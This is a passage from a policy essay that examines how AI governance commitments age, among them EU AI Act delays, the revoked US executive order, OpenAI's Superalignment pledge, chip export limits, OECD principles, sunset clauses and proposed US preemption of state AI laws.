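The high-risk rules are the largest part of the Act. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, grading exams and assessing loans, as well as AI that keeps products like medical devices safe. The rules were in the draft from the start, and new technology did not make them outdated. They were late because other people had to finish two pieces of work first.

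One was the harmonized standards, which are standards the EU has officially recognized. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission requested the standards a month before Parliament adopted its position, so the experts began writing them while the legal text was still changing. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service, records that the experts missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025. Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the standards' complexity, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements with no precedent in existing standards.

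In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency steps, asking for a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the full set available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). So far one standard is available, dated 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

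Member states also had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. The deadline was August 2025, and Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that many missed that date too. Caroli (2025), who negotiated the Act on Parliament's side, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that this was the more serious delay. She notes that companies can prove compliance without following a standard, but the law cannot work in a country where nobody has the job of enforcing it.

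### Postponing the high-risk rules

The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, explaining in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that missing standards and delays in designating authorities could considerably raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission called the amendments technical and did no impact assessment, in which it would normally have compared this saving with the harm the rules might have prevented.

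The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to an event. Rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and rules for products after 12 months, with a latest date for each. Caroli quickly saw that a company that wanted more time could get it by slowing down the standards. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by dropping the trigger and making the latest dates fixed. As a result, the rules cannot start early if the standards are ready early, and they will start without standards if the experts are late again, unless the legislators grant another delay.

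| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending law only just arrived in time. The Official Journal text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bears the date 8 July 2026. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original dates. (Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which must be a mistake. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).)

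Delaying the start of a law can leave a permanent gap in its coverage. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that some of the most sensitive systems could therefore escape oversight permanently. The amending law clarifies that the exemption applies to the type of system, so a developer that sells one copy before December 2027 may keep selling identical copies afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private recruitment or credit software has no such deadline. Developers update most software often, which will bring many systems under the rules, but the exemption gives them a reason to avoid large changes.

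Vera Lúcia Raposo, another critic, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's faults are in its design and that new dates won't fix them. A standard meant for hospitals, police and schools may fit none of them well. Too few organizations are qualified to assess systems under several EU laws at once. A company that was waiting for a standard in 2026 may still be waiting at the end of 2027. This last problem is the most worrying because the new dates, like the old ones, assume that standards will be ready in time. The first standard appeared six weeks after Raposo's article, so there is progress, though it is slow.

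### A review calendar that nobody moved

*Article 112*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the EU AI Act, gives the law's review dates. Once a year, the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also produce a broader report on the high-risk categories and supervision by 2 August 2028, an evaluation of the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and an assessment of enforcement by 2 August 2031. The report and the evaluation then recur every four years.

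The amending law postponed the start dates but not these review dates. The 2028 report was meant to draw on two years of experience with the rules for listed uses. It will now draw on eight months, and it is due on the day the rules for products begin. The 2029 evaluation will draw on 20 months of experience with listed uses instead of three years. A legislature that postpones a duty should also reconsider the reviews that depend on it, so that they don't come due before there is evidence to assess.

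So far the Act's largest revisions have come from outside its scheduled reviews. The general-purpose chapter came from negotiations, and the postponement came from consultations that the Commission held in 2025. The yearly review may have contributed to one change, a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators cited the duty to keep the Act's bans under review when they added this one. It was not among the measures the Commission had proposed, but it became binding a little over a year later, on 2 December 2026.

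Schrepel would replace many of the law's fixed dates with event triggers. The EU would have to revise the law if reported incidents, or compliance costs for small companies, passed a stated level. He complains that the current process goes through the Commission, which he considers a slow bottleneck. His proposal suits rules already in operation, but it could not have helped with the high-risk rules because they had not yet had any effects to measure.

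The provisions that needed the least preparation by others have lasted best. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, that took effect in February 2025. The general-purpose rules also started on time, in August 2025. They were missing from the 2021 draft but now apply more than two years before the rules at its center. The Commission's AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, is their only enforcer. Instead of standards, they rely on a voluntary Code of Practice that nearly a thousand participants helped write. It came out three weeks before the duties began. Uuk grants that the code may have flaws but values it because the EU can update it without reopening the law. Companies can also refuse to sign it, as Meta did.

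### An executive order that outlived no election

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies roughly 150 tasks, most of them due within a year. It also required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including its safety test results and the measures protecting its weights. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry.

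President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had no expiry date, but any president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Its long-term duties therefore depended on a sympathetic successor or an act of Congress, and neither came. Donald Trump promised during the campaign to revoke the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under 15 months after it was issued.

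Executive Order 14110 was revoked a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model known to have passed the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The reporting duty already applied before then, because it also covered companies planning such a model. But the Commerce Department needed a regulation to make quarterly reporting routine. It proposed one in September 2024 and had not finished it when the administration changed.

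Much of the work agencies had completed stayed in use. The standards agency NIST had published its guidance on the risks of generative AI. Federal departments had appointed chief AI officers and adopted minimum safeguards for their riskiest uses of AI, and the Trump administration kept versions of both in new instructions in April 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration launched within days of signing the order, also survived, but with a different purpose. Kraus notes that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the order.

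Early deadlines may help when a drafter suspects that a commitment may not outlast the next election. The tasks with early deadlines produced institutions and documents that a successor had to decide to abolish one at a time, whereas a single sentence ended the reporting duty, which was supposed to run indefinitely.

### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its Superalignment pledge on 5 July 2023. It gave a new team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Over those four years, it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work.

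The promise was unusually concrete, with an amount and a deadline. It could hold only if the team's leaders stayed, they and the rest of the company kept agreeing about priorities, and computing power reserved for safety stayed reserved when other teams wanted it. All three conditions failed. In May 2024, ten months into the four-year pledge, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, dividing its work among other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune magazine reported that the company had never given the team the promised share and repeatedly turned down its requests.

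OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 would have aged even if the company had kept it, because the amount was fixed while AI companies have been expanding very fast. If OpenAI's total tripled each year, the pledged amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026 (20% divided by 27). Chips that the company had ordered but not yet received in 2023 would slow the decline at first but make little difference by 2026. A pledge of a share of each year's computing power would have kept its value, but it would also have cost OpenAI far more, which may be why the company did not make one.

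Nobody outside OpenAI could check the 20% either. The company did not publish how much computing power it had, what would count as alignment work, or how much the team should receive each year. As with Anthropic's commitment to pause, the company itself judged whether it had kept its promise. Setting a four-year total without yearly amounts also made it easy to postpone the spending.

The team's research held up better than the pledge. In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising superhuman AI. The same month, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Leike soon began similar work at Anthropic.

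### Export limits that chipmakers designed around

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it exceeded both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. The exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips.

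The rule was based on the assumption that a chip below either limit would be of little use for frontier AI. Nvidia disproved this about a month later, when it confirmed in November 2022 that it was selling the A800 in China. The A800 was a version of the restricted A100 with the data link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and the processor unchanged, which made it somewhat worse for training very large models but still extremely useful. Nvidia later released the H800, a slower version of its next model.

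The department closed this route in October 2023 by replacing the data-link limit with a second, lower processing limit for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. This was meant to stop companies from combining several weaker chips. The revision took about a year, even though the department can issue such rules without the usual public comment. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said to expect updates at least annually.

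Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score about half the 2022 limit and very fast memory. The fast memory suits it to running models, which requires moving a lot of data for each word produced. The reasoning models that developers began selling in late 2024 use far more computing power after training than earlier models did. The rule measured the right quantity for training but not for running models, which was becoming more important.

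From then on, the controls changed more because of politics than because of technology. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, and in July it said it would grant them. In January 2026 it made chips with up to 21,000 on the same scale, more than four times the 2022 limit, eligible for case-by-case licenses.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, lasted less time. It divided the world into three groups of countries, capped chip exports to the middle group through 2027, and for the first time controlled the export of weights from the most powerful closed models. Companies had 120 days to prepare, so most of the duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, after a new president had taken office. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

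The basic policy has nonetheless lasted more than four years, including through a change of governing party. The regulations still contain the figure of 4,800, the licensing system is still running, and China cannot freely buy the best American chips.

### Principles with a review date

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Five cover AI systems, which should, for example, respect human rights and be transparent, robust and safe. The other five are recommendations to governments, such as to fund research and prepare workers. None of the ten is legally binding or contains a number.

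The OECD's 2019 AI Principles aged least of the five documents, but parts of them still became outdated. The 2019 text defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. That list left out the essays a chatbot writes and the pictures an image generator makes. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the OECD added "content" to the outputs and removed the requirement that people define the objectives. In May 2024, it revised the principles themselves. Among other changes, it asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that could cause undue harm, and gave more attention to misinformation and the environment.

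The OECD's 2019 AI principles required the responsible committee to report within five years on how countries were carrying them out, and the OECD finished revising the principles just before that deadline. Member governments had little reason to block the revision, since it placed no new binding obligations on them.

The principles have lasted longer because other bodies borrowed from them. The G20 adopted similar ones within weeks. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records that Parliament changed the AI Act's definition of AI in June 2023 to match the OECD's. Copying a definition into binding law makes it harder to abandon, but also harder to correct, because each copy then needs its own amendment.

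### How the five commitments aged

| Commitment | Technology | Politics | Missing groundwork | Time to first clear failure | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (draft of 2021) | Categories based on use left out general-purpose models | Demands for lighter regulation supported the delay | Late standards and national authorities | 19 months, when ChatGPT appeared | Bans, high-risk categories, rules for general-purpose models |
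| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | No clear failure | A new president revoked it | Reporting regulation unfinished | 15 months | Guidance, agency safeguards, the 10^26 figure |
| Superalignment pledge (2023) | A fixed amount of computing power would have shrunk as a share | Leaders left and priorities changed inside the company | No yearly amounts and no outside check | 10 months | Published research and grants |
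| Chip export limits (2022) | Nvidia redesigned its chips; running models became more important | Reversals on the H20; Diffusion Rule rescinded | Not a main cause | 1 month | Licensing system, the 4,800 figure |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Definition left out generated content | No clear failure | Little needed | 3.5 years, when ChatGPT appeared | All ten principles and recommendations, reworded |

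The three kinds of ageing call for different remedies. When technology causes the failure, as with the A800, being able to revise the commitment quickly is enough. When the groundwork is missing, revision doesn't help, and a later start date helps only if somebody finishes the work in the meantime. Political failure is the hardest to repair, because the people who could revise the commitment no longer want it. It also happened quickly. The executive order, the Superalignment pledge and the Diffusion Rule each ended within 15 months, and only the pledge had a serious technical flaw by then.

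Five cases cannot establish how often any of this happens. They are famous partly because so much went wrong with them, and a rule that worked quietly for ten years would not have been included. The cases are also not independent, since ChatGPT exposed the weakness in two of them and a single American election ended both the executive order and the Diffusion Rule. Dating the failures also involves judgment. Someone could date the AI Act's first failure to August 2021, when critics described the gap, or to August 2025, when states missed their deadline.

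All of these cases are also long commitments, so they offer no comparison with short ones. A one-year executive order might have achieved less, or it might have pushed Congress to act. How long a document lasts is also a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. The 2022 chip limits failed within weeks, but they probably still slowed China's AI developers more than the OECD Principles changed anyone's behavior in seven years.

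### Whether principles last longer than numbers

The OECD's ten AI principles may have lasted because they asked for so little. A company can hardly be caught breaking a principle that AI should be "robust", and a rule that nobody can break is unlikely to become obsolete. Drafters are often advised to write principles into a long commitment and leave numbers out. The OECD principles seem to support that advice, since they were still in place years after Nvidia first redesigned a chip to fit under US export limits, but they are weaker evidence for it if they lasted only because they demanded little.

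The AI Act offers a better comparison, since it puts general and specific duties into one binding law. Its eight original bans use general language, carry heavy fines and have stayed in force unchanged, and a ninth has been added. That counts in favor of principles, although few companies made money from the banned practices, so few had a reason to oppose the bans.

The AI literacy duty also stated a principle rather than a number. From February 2025 it required every company that supplied or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. The Commission estimated that easing this duty would save businesses about €223 million a year, more than any other change in the package. In July 2026, less than 18 months after the duty took effect, legislators reduced it to taking "measures to support" literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. One complaint was that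 the original duty was too vague for companies to tell how much training was enough.

Some numerical thresholds have lasted. The 10^26 threshold outlived the order that introduced it, and the EU's 10^25 is still in the AI Act, although both cover different models from the ones their drafters had in mind. In the chip rule, the limit on data-link speed failed in a month because Nvidia could slow the link and still sell nearly the same chip. The processing limit is still in the regulations four years later because Nvidia had to give up much of the speed that customers were paying for to get under it.

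What people stood to lose seems to explain these cases better than how general the commitments were. A commitment tends to last when the people it binds lose little by keeping it, or when they would lose something they value by evading it. The first kind is easy to write and often achieves little. To write the second kind, a drafter should ask what a competent engineer would change to get below any numerical threshold, and how much worse the product would then be.

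## Setting an expiry date

President Biden's executive order on AI ended when a new president revoked it, whereas the AI Elections Accord ended on a date its signatories had set. A legislature can set an end date with a sunset clause, which makes all or part of a law lapse on that date unless the legislature votes to renew it. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the renewal and the president must sign it, as with a new law.

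A review clause is much weaker than an expiry date. The EU AI Act, for example, will stay in force even if the European Commission is late with its 2029 evaluation or nobody acts on the findings.

| | No clause | Review clause | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The law continues | The law continues, although an official has missed a duty | The law lapses |
| Who needs to win a vote | Opponents, to repeal it | Whoever wants a change after the review | Supporters, to renew it |
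| Likely harm from inaction | An obsolete rule | An obsolete rule that someone may have noticed | A coverage gap |

When a law lapses, an older version of the same statute may return, or there may be no rule at all, depending on what the law replaced. If the law had displaced state laws, the states may regulate again.

### The case for a forced second look

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the need for an army at least that often and give opponents regular chances to warn the public. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years, since no generation had the right to bind the next. James Madison replied that the lobbying before each deadline would make government unstable.

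Gersen (2007) gives the main modern defense of laws with an end date in *Temporary Legislation*, arguing that they let legislators act on what they know now and decide again once they know more. This helps when the first decision is likely to be wrong, but is mostly a nuisance when it is likely to be right. Fear can also distort a decision made just after a disaster, and it may have faded by the time the law is up for renewal. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks especially well.

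Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses damage lawmaking and lack the benefits their supporters describe. Kysar denies that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The disagreement is largely about whether legislators examine a law when it comes up for renewal. Gersen concedes that they might not. A temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one, and legislators may examine it less closely each time it comes back, so a bad law could last longer through repeated renewals than it would have as a single permanent act.

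Experimental laws apply a rule for a fixed period, often in one place or to one group, so that officials can compare the results with what happened where the rule did not apply. An ordinary sunset clause has no comparison group, so when an AI safety rule comes up for renewal after three years without a catastrophe, legislators will not know whether the rule prevented one.

### What expiry costs, and who gains from it

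Gersen shows that passing a temporary law repeatedly need not take more effort than passing a permanent one once. Supporters of a permanent law must also defend it against repeal, whereas opponents of a short-lived law can save their effort for the renewal. Suppose a permanent law takes 10 units of effort to pass and 2 a year to defend, while a three-year version takes 7 units each time it is passed and no defense in between. Over nine years, the permanent law takes 28 units and the temporary one 21. If defense takes only 1 unit a year, the permanent law takes less effort, at 19 units. Expiry dates move effort to later legislatures, but whether they increase the total depends on how hard opponents fight.

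An expiry date also changes what a law is worth to the companies that benefit from it. In Gersen's simplest calculation, a law brings a benefit v each year, and people value next year's benefit at δ times this year's. A permanent law is then worth v/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, it is worth 10v. Three years of the same law are worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v, and ten years are worth about 6.5v.

These figures assume that nobody renews the law. If a company expects an 80% chance of renewal every three years, the three-year law is worth 2.71v/(1 − 0.8 × 0.729), or about 6.5v. A ten-year law that certainly ends is worth about the same, so the company should lobby equally hard for either. A short term is therefore a real concession only if renewal is in doubt.

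Legislators may gain from short terms too. Gersen notes that they can sometimes get more from interest groups through a series of short deals than through one long one. Anyone who can block a renewal can also demand something in exchange for letting it pass. Elbridge Gerry supported a sunset clause in the First Congress because without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal. But a sunset clause lets them block a renewal instead, which shifts the advantage from the law's supporters to its opponents.

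### What happened to earlier sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about half the states soon had one. These laws mostly set end dates for agencies and licensing boards, so that a legislature would have to decide whether each was still worth having. Enthusiasm faded within a few years. Gersen recounts that the reviews took a lot of work for uncertain benefits. One study found that Tennessee's legislators reviewed agencies more, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

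Recent work is more favorable to sunset laws. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a 2025 study by Jones and Quandt that associates the most consistent economic gains with sunsets for whole agencies. Sunsets for individual rules helped only where the legislature seriously reviewed the rules and they would actually lapse without a vote. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The size of the gains varied considerably between states.

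Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes another use, in which the legislature threatens not to renew an agency in order to reduce the governor's influence over it. This may be good for democratic control, but it means a completed review does not necessarily show that anyone checked whether the rules still fit the facts. The state studies also have limited relevance to AI safety. They mainly examine whether sunsets remove unnecessary regulation, but a drafter of safety rules also needs to know how often sunsets remove necessary regulation.

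Gersen's history of temporary laws includes almost every possible outcome. The table gives six examples.

| Law | Original term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| English law releasing honest bankrupts from their debts (1705) | 3 years | Parliament continued it several times, then absorbed it into a new law in 1732 |
| US Sedition Act (1798) | Under 3 years | Lapsed in 1801 |
| US Bankruptcy Act (1800) | 5 years | Congress repealed it after three |
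| Federal ban on state taxes on internet access (1998) | 3 years | Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 |
| US independent counsel law (1978) | 5 years | Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse in 1999 |
| US ban on certain assault weapons (1994) | 10 years | Lapsed in 2004 |

The six well-known laws show that an expiry date is a poor prediction of when a law will end, but they can't be used to estimate a renewal rate. Some laws expire so regularly that renewal becomes routine. For example, every five years Congress renews the fees that drug companies pay for US reviews of their products.

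### The Patriot Act's temporary powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act expanded the government's surveillance powers and set 16 of its provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. The fear of a rushed decision was well founded, and the expiry date meant Congress would have to vote again in calmer times to keep those provisions.

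The first renewal was contentious, and Congress needed short extensions before it passed a longer bill in March 2006. That bill made 14 of the 16 temporary provisions permanent, so Congress was no longer scheduled to review them.

Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, kept an end date. Congress extended it repeatedly, including for four years in May 2011. The public did not know then that the government was using it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in June 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorize the collection. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended the bulk collection.

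The reform is probably the best result anyone can claim for a sunset clause. Without the deadline, supporters of the program could have blocked any reform by doing nothing. But the information behind the reform came from a leak and a lawsuit, and the 2011 deadline had achieved nothing without them. A drafter who wants a commitment to be reviewed on good information has to plan how reviewers will get that information, as well as when they will vote.

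The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on terms. Congress had already set out what would happen in a lapse. The text on business records went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, which covered only a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car rental firms, but investigators could still use the newer powers in cases they had already opened.

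### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015) protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress gave it a ten-year term. Almost everyone involved wants to renew it, but for more than a year it has alternated between lapses and short extensions.

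| Period | Status | Length |
|---|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force | Almost 10 years |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed | 6 weeks |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | 11 weeks |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed | 3 days |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | 8 months |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | 10 weeks |

All three extensions came in funding bills. The first was in the November 2025 bill that reopened the federal government, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that the law lapsed a second time and was renewed in February. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the current extension,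 which ends on 11 December.

The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the proposed renewal has support in both parties and both houses, and that a House committee approved its own version unanimously. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with a federal agency with the same initials. Paul's concern about speech may be reasonable, but the law's expiry gave him a way to press it that a permanent law would not have.

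The harm so far seems modest. Sharing threat information stayed legal during the lapses, but companies lost liability protection for anything they shared, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. The February renewal applied retroactively to 30 September 2025 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), but a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 could not have known it would. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting.

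In the earlier cost model, an expiry date does harm only while the rule is not in force. CISA 2015 has been out of force for only about 45 days, but companies have had to plan around a possible lapse for over a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that the short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law long-term. The model leaves out the harm from this uncertainty, so it probably understates how harmful an expiry date is for any rule that companies must invest to use.

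The expiry date did not lead Congress to review the law much either. Over 14 months of deadlines, Congress has passed three short extensions but has not updated the law for AI. Daniel would like it to update the law's definitions, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal, also citing AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws very quickly. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House's annual defense bill contains such a renewal but the Senate's does not.

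### Temporary bans on state AI laws

Congress has also considered expiry dates for federal preemption, which displaces state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate removed this ban in July by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

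The ban was formally temporary, but ten years is a very long time in AI. OpenAI did not exist ten years before the Senate's vote. The ban also came with no federal safety standard, so it would have created a coverage gap immediately. The expiry date would only have limited how long that gap could last.

Supporters of preemption often cite the 1998 ban on state taxes on internet access. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, replies that the tax ban covered one well-defined activity and had a sunset clause, while the AI ban was far broader. The comparison is fair, but Congress extended the three-year tax ban until it became permanent, so states had good reason to doubt that a ten-year AI ban would end on schedule.

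A better argument for temporary preemption is that it gives Congress time to write a national standard before companies have to follow many different state laws. A House bill of September 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki, states that preemption should have precise definitions and "be time limited". On this view, the expiry date keeps pressure on Congress to finish the standard, because companies lose their protection from state laws if it isn't done in time.

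The Great American AI Act came closer to this model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would also have required large frontier developers to write risk plans before releasing new models and to report serious incidents.

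Even with the shorter term, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption, writes Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The following month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, drops the three-year limit and sets no expiry date for preemption. The sponsors instead narrowed preemption to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they handle those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets of preemption.

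| Proposal | State laws displaced | Term | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget provision, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years | The Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models | 3 years | The sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | No end date | With House committees since 23 July |

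King, who supports the bill, thinks its narrower scope answers the main objection to the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption without a sunset would permanently stop states from acting. The group also points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the bill depends on a market for outside assessors that would take years to develop. This second problem seems more serious, and a later start date for preemption, such as the day when enough assessors have licenses, would solve it better than an expiry date.

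The FRONTIER Act puts short expiry dates on the government's strongest power over developers. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend its development or use. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue a second one on the same facts. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new written finding based on the facts at the time. These limits protect developers from an official who would rather leave an order in place than reconsider it. The bill sets no expiry date for its restriction on the states.

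### Why preemption and safety duties need different expiry dates

If a safety duty expires because Congress fails to act, developers benefit because they no longer have to perform it, but this is likely to leave a gap in coverage. If preemption expires for the same reason, developers lose because states can enforce their own laws again, which is likely to create overlapping or conflicting rules.

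The bargaining over a renewal also depends on which provision is expiring. If a safety duty were about to expire, a senator in Paul's position could demand a weaker one in exchange for renewing it. If preemption were about to expire, the same senator could demand stronger federal safety rules, and developers would have a reason to accept them. Someone who mainly fears too little regulation should therefore want an expiry date on preemption but not on safety duties, and someone who mainly fears too much should want the reverse.

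A federal law is dangerous if its safety duty expires while its preemption of state law continues. Once the duty lapses, developers have no federal obligation and states cannot impose their own. A drafter can prevent this by making preemption end whenever the federal duty does. State laws would then return if Congress deadlocked, and both developers and safety advocates would have something to lose from a missed renewal.

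When a federal preemption expires, state laws can take effect quickly only if they have already been passed. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting laws on the three subjects as well as enforcing them. If Congress used that wording in a three-year preemption, legislatures could not start passing new laws on those subjects until it ended, so states would go without them for even longer. Barring only enforcement would let legislatures pass laws in advance that take effect the day the preemption ends.

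### Length, default, evidence and time for renewal

The term should be long enough to produce evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the main regulations. If Congress needs a year to pass a renewal, a three-year term leaves only 18 months of experience to judge. A drafter who wants two years of experience needs a term of at least three and a half years, or longer if companies must first build something expensive.

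The exact date matters as well. CISA 2015 first expired on the last day of the federal fiscal year, so its renewal became part of a fight over government funding. This had some benefit, because the funding bills revived the law when it had no other way through the Senate, but only for weeks or months at a time.

A rule need not lapse completely when it expires. The drafter can restore an earlier text, as Congress did with the Patriot Act, or let the rule continue for a fixed period while the legislature debates. For a safety duty, it would be sensible to keep the basic parts, such as incident reporting, and let only the detailed or burdensome parts expire. Expiry can also depend on an event instead of a date. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. The White House pledges of July 2023 provide little,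 because nobody can say whether the regulation that would end them has arrived.

The law should also state what evidence a renewal requires and who must supply it. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which deals with emergency laws, treats reviews as central to making sunset clauses work. The 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act are a good model for small decisions, because an old finding isn't enough to renew one. A legislature can't easily bind itself this way, but it can order an independent report on a few stated questions, such as whether companies complied, what the rule cost and which new models it missed.

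That report should arrive at least a year before the expiry date. But extra time helps only if the problem is workload, and Congress has had more than enough time to deal with CISA 2015. A guaranteed vote would do more against a single opponent. Gersen describes a 1979 proposal by Senator Edward Kennedy for regular reviews of federal agencies, in which the president would send recommendations to Congress. If the responsible committees had not acted within a year, the recommendations would have gone automatically to a vote in each house. Congress never adopted a general system of this kind, but a drafter could put the same rule into a single AI law.

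## What drug regulation shows about provisional approval and deadlines

Drug regulators routinely make a second decision on the same product, using trial results. Their records are therefore a better guide than the history of sunset laws to how often planned revisions happen and how long they take.

A provisional approval lets a company sell a product before the evidence is complete. The company must then supply the remaining evidence, and the regulator decides again. In the earlier example about publishing a model's weights, a recall that was certain to work raised the value of publishing at once from 14 to 26, while waiting a year was worth 16. If the recall works only with probability p, publishing at once is worth 14 + 12p, which is more than waiting is worth if p is greater than 1/6. Even an unreliable recall can therefore justify early access, but only because the example assumes that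 a dangerous model does no harm in its first year.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

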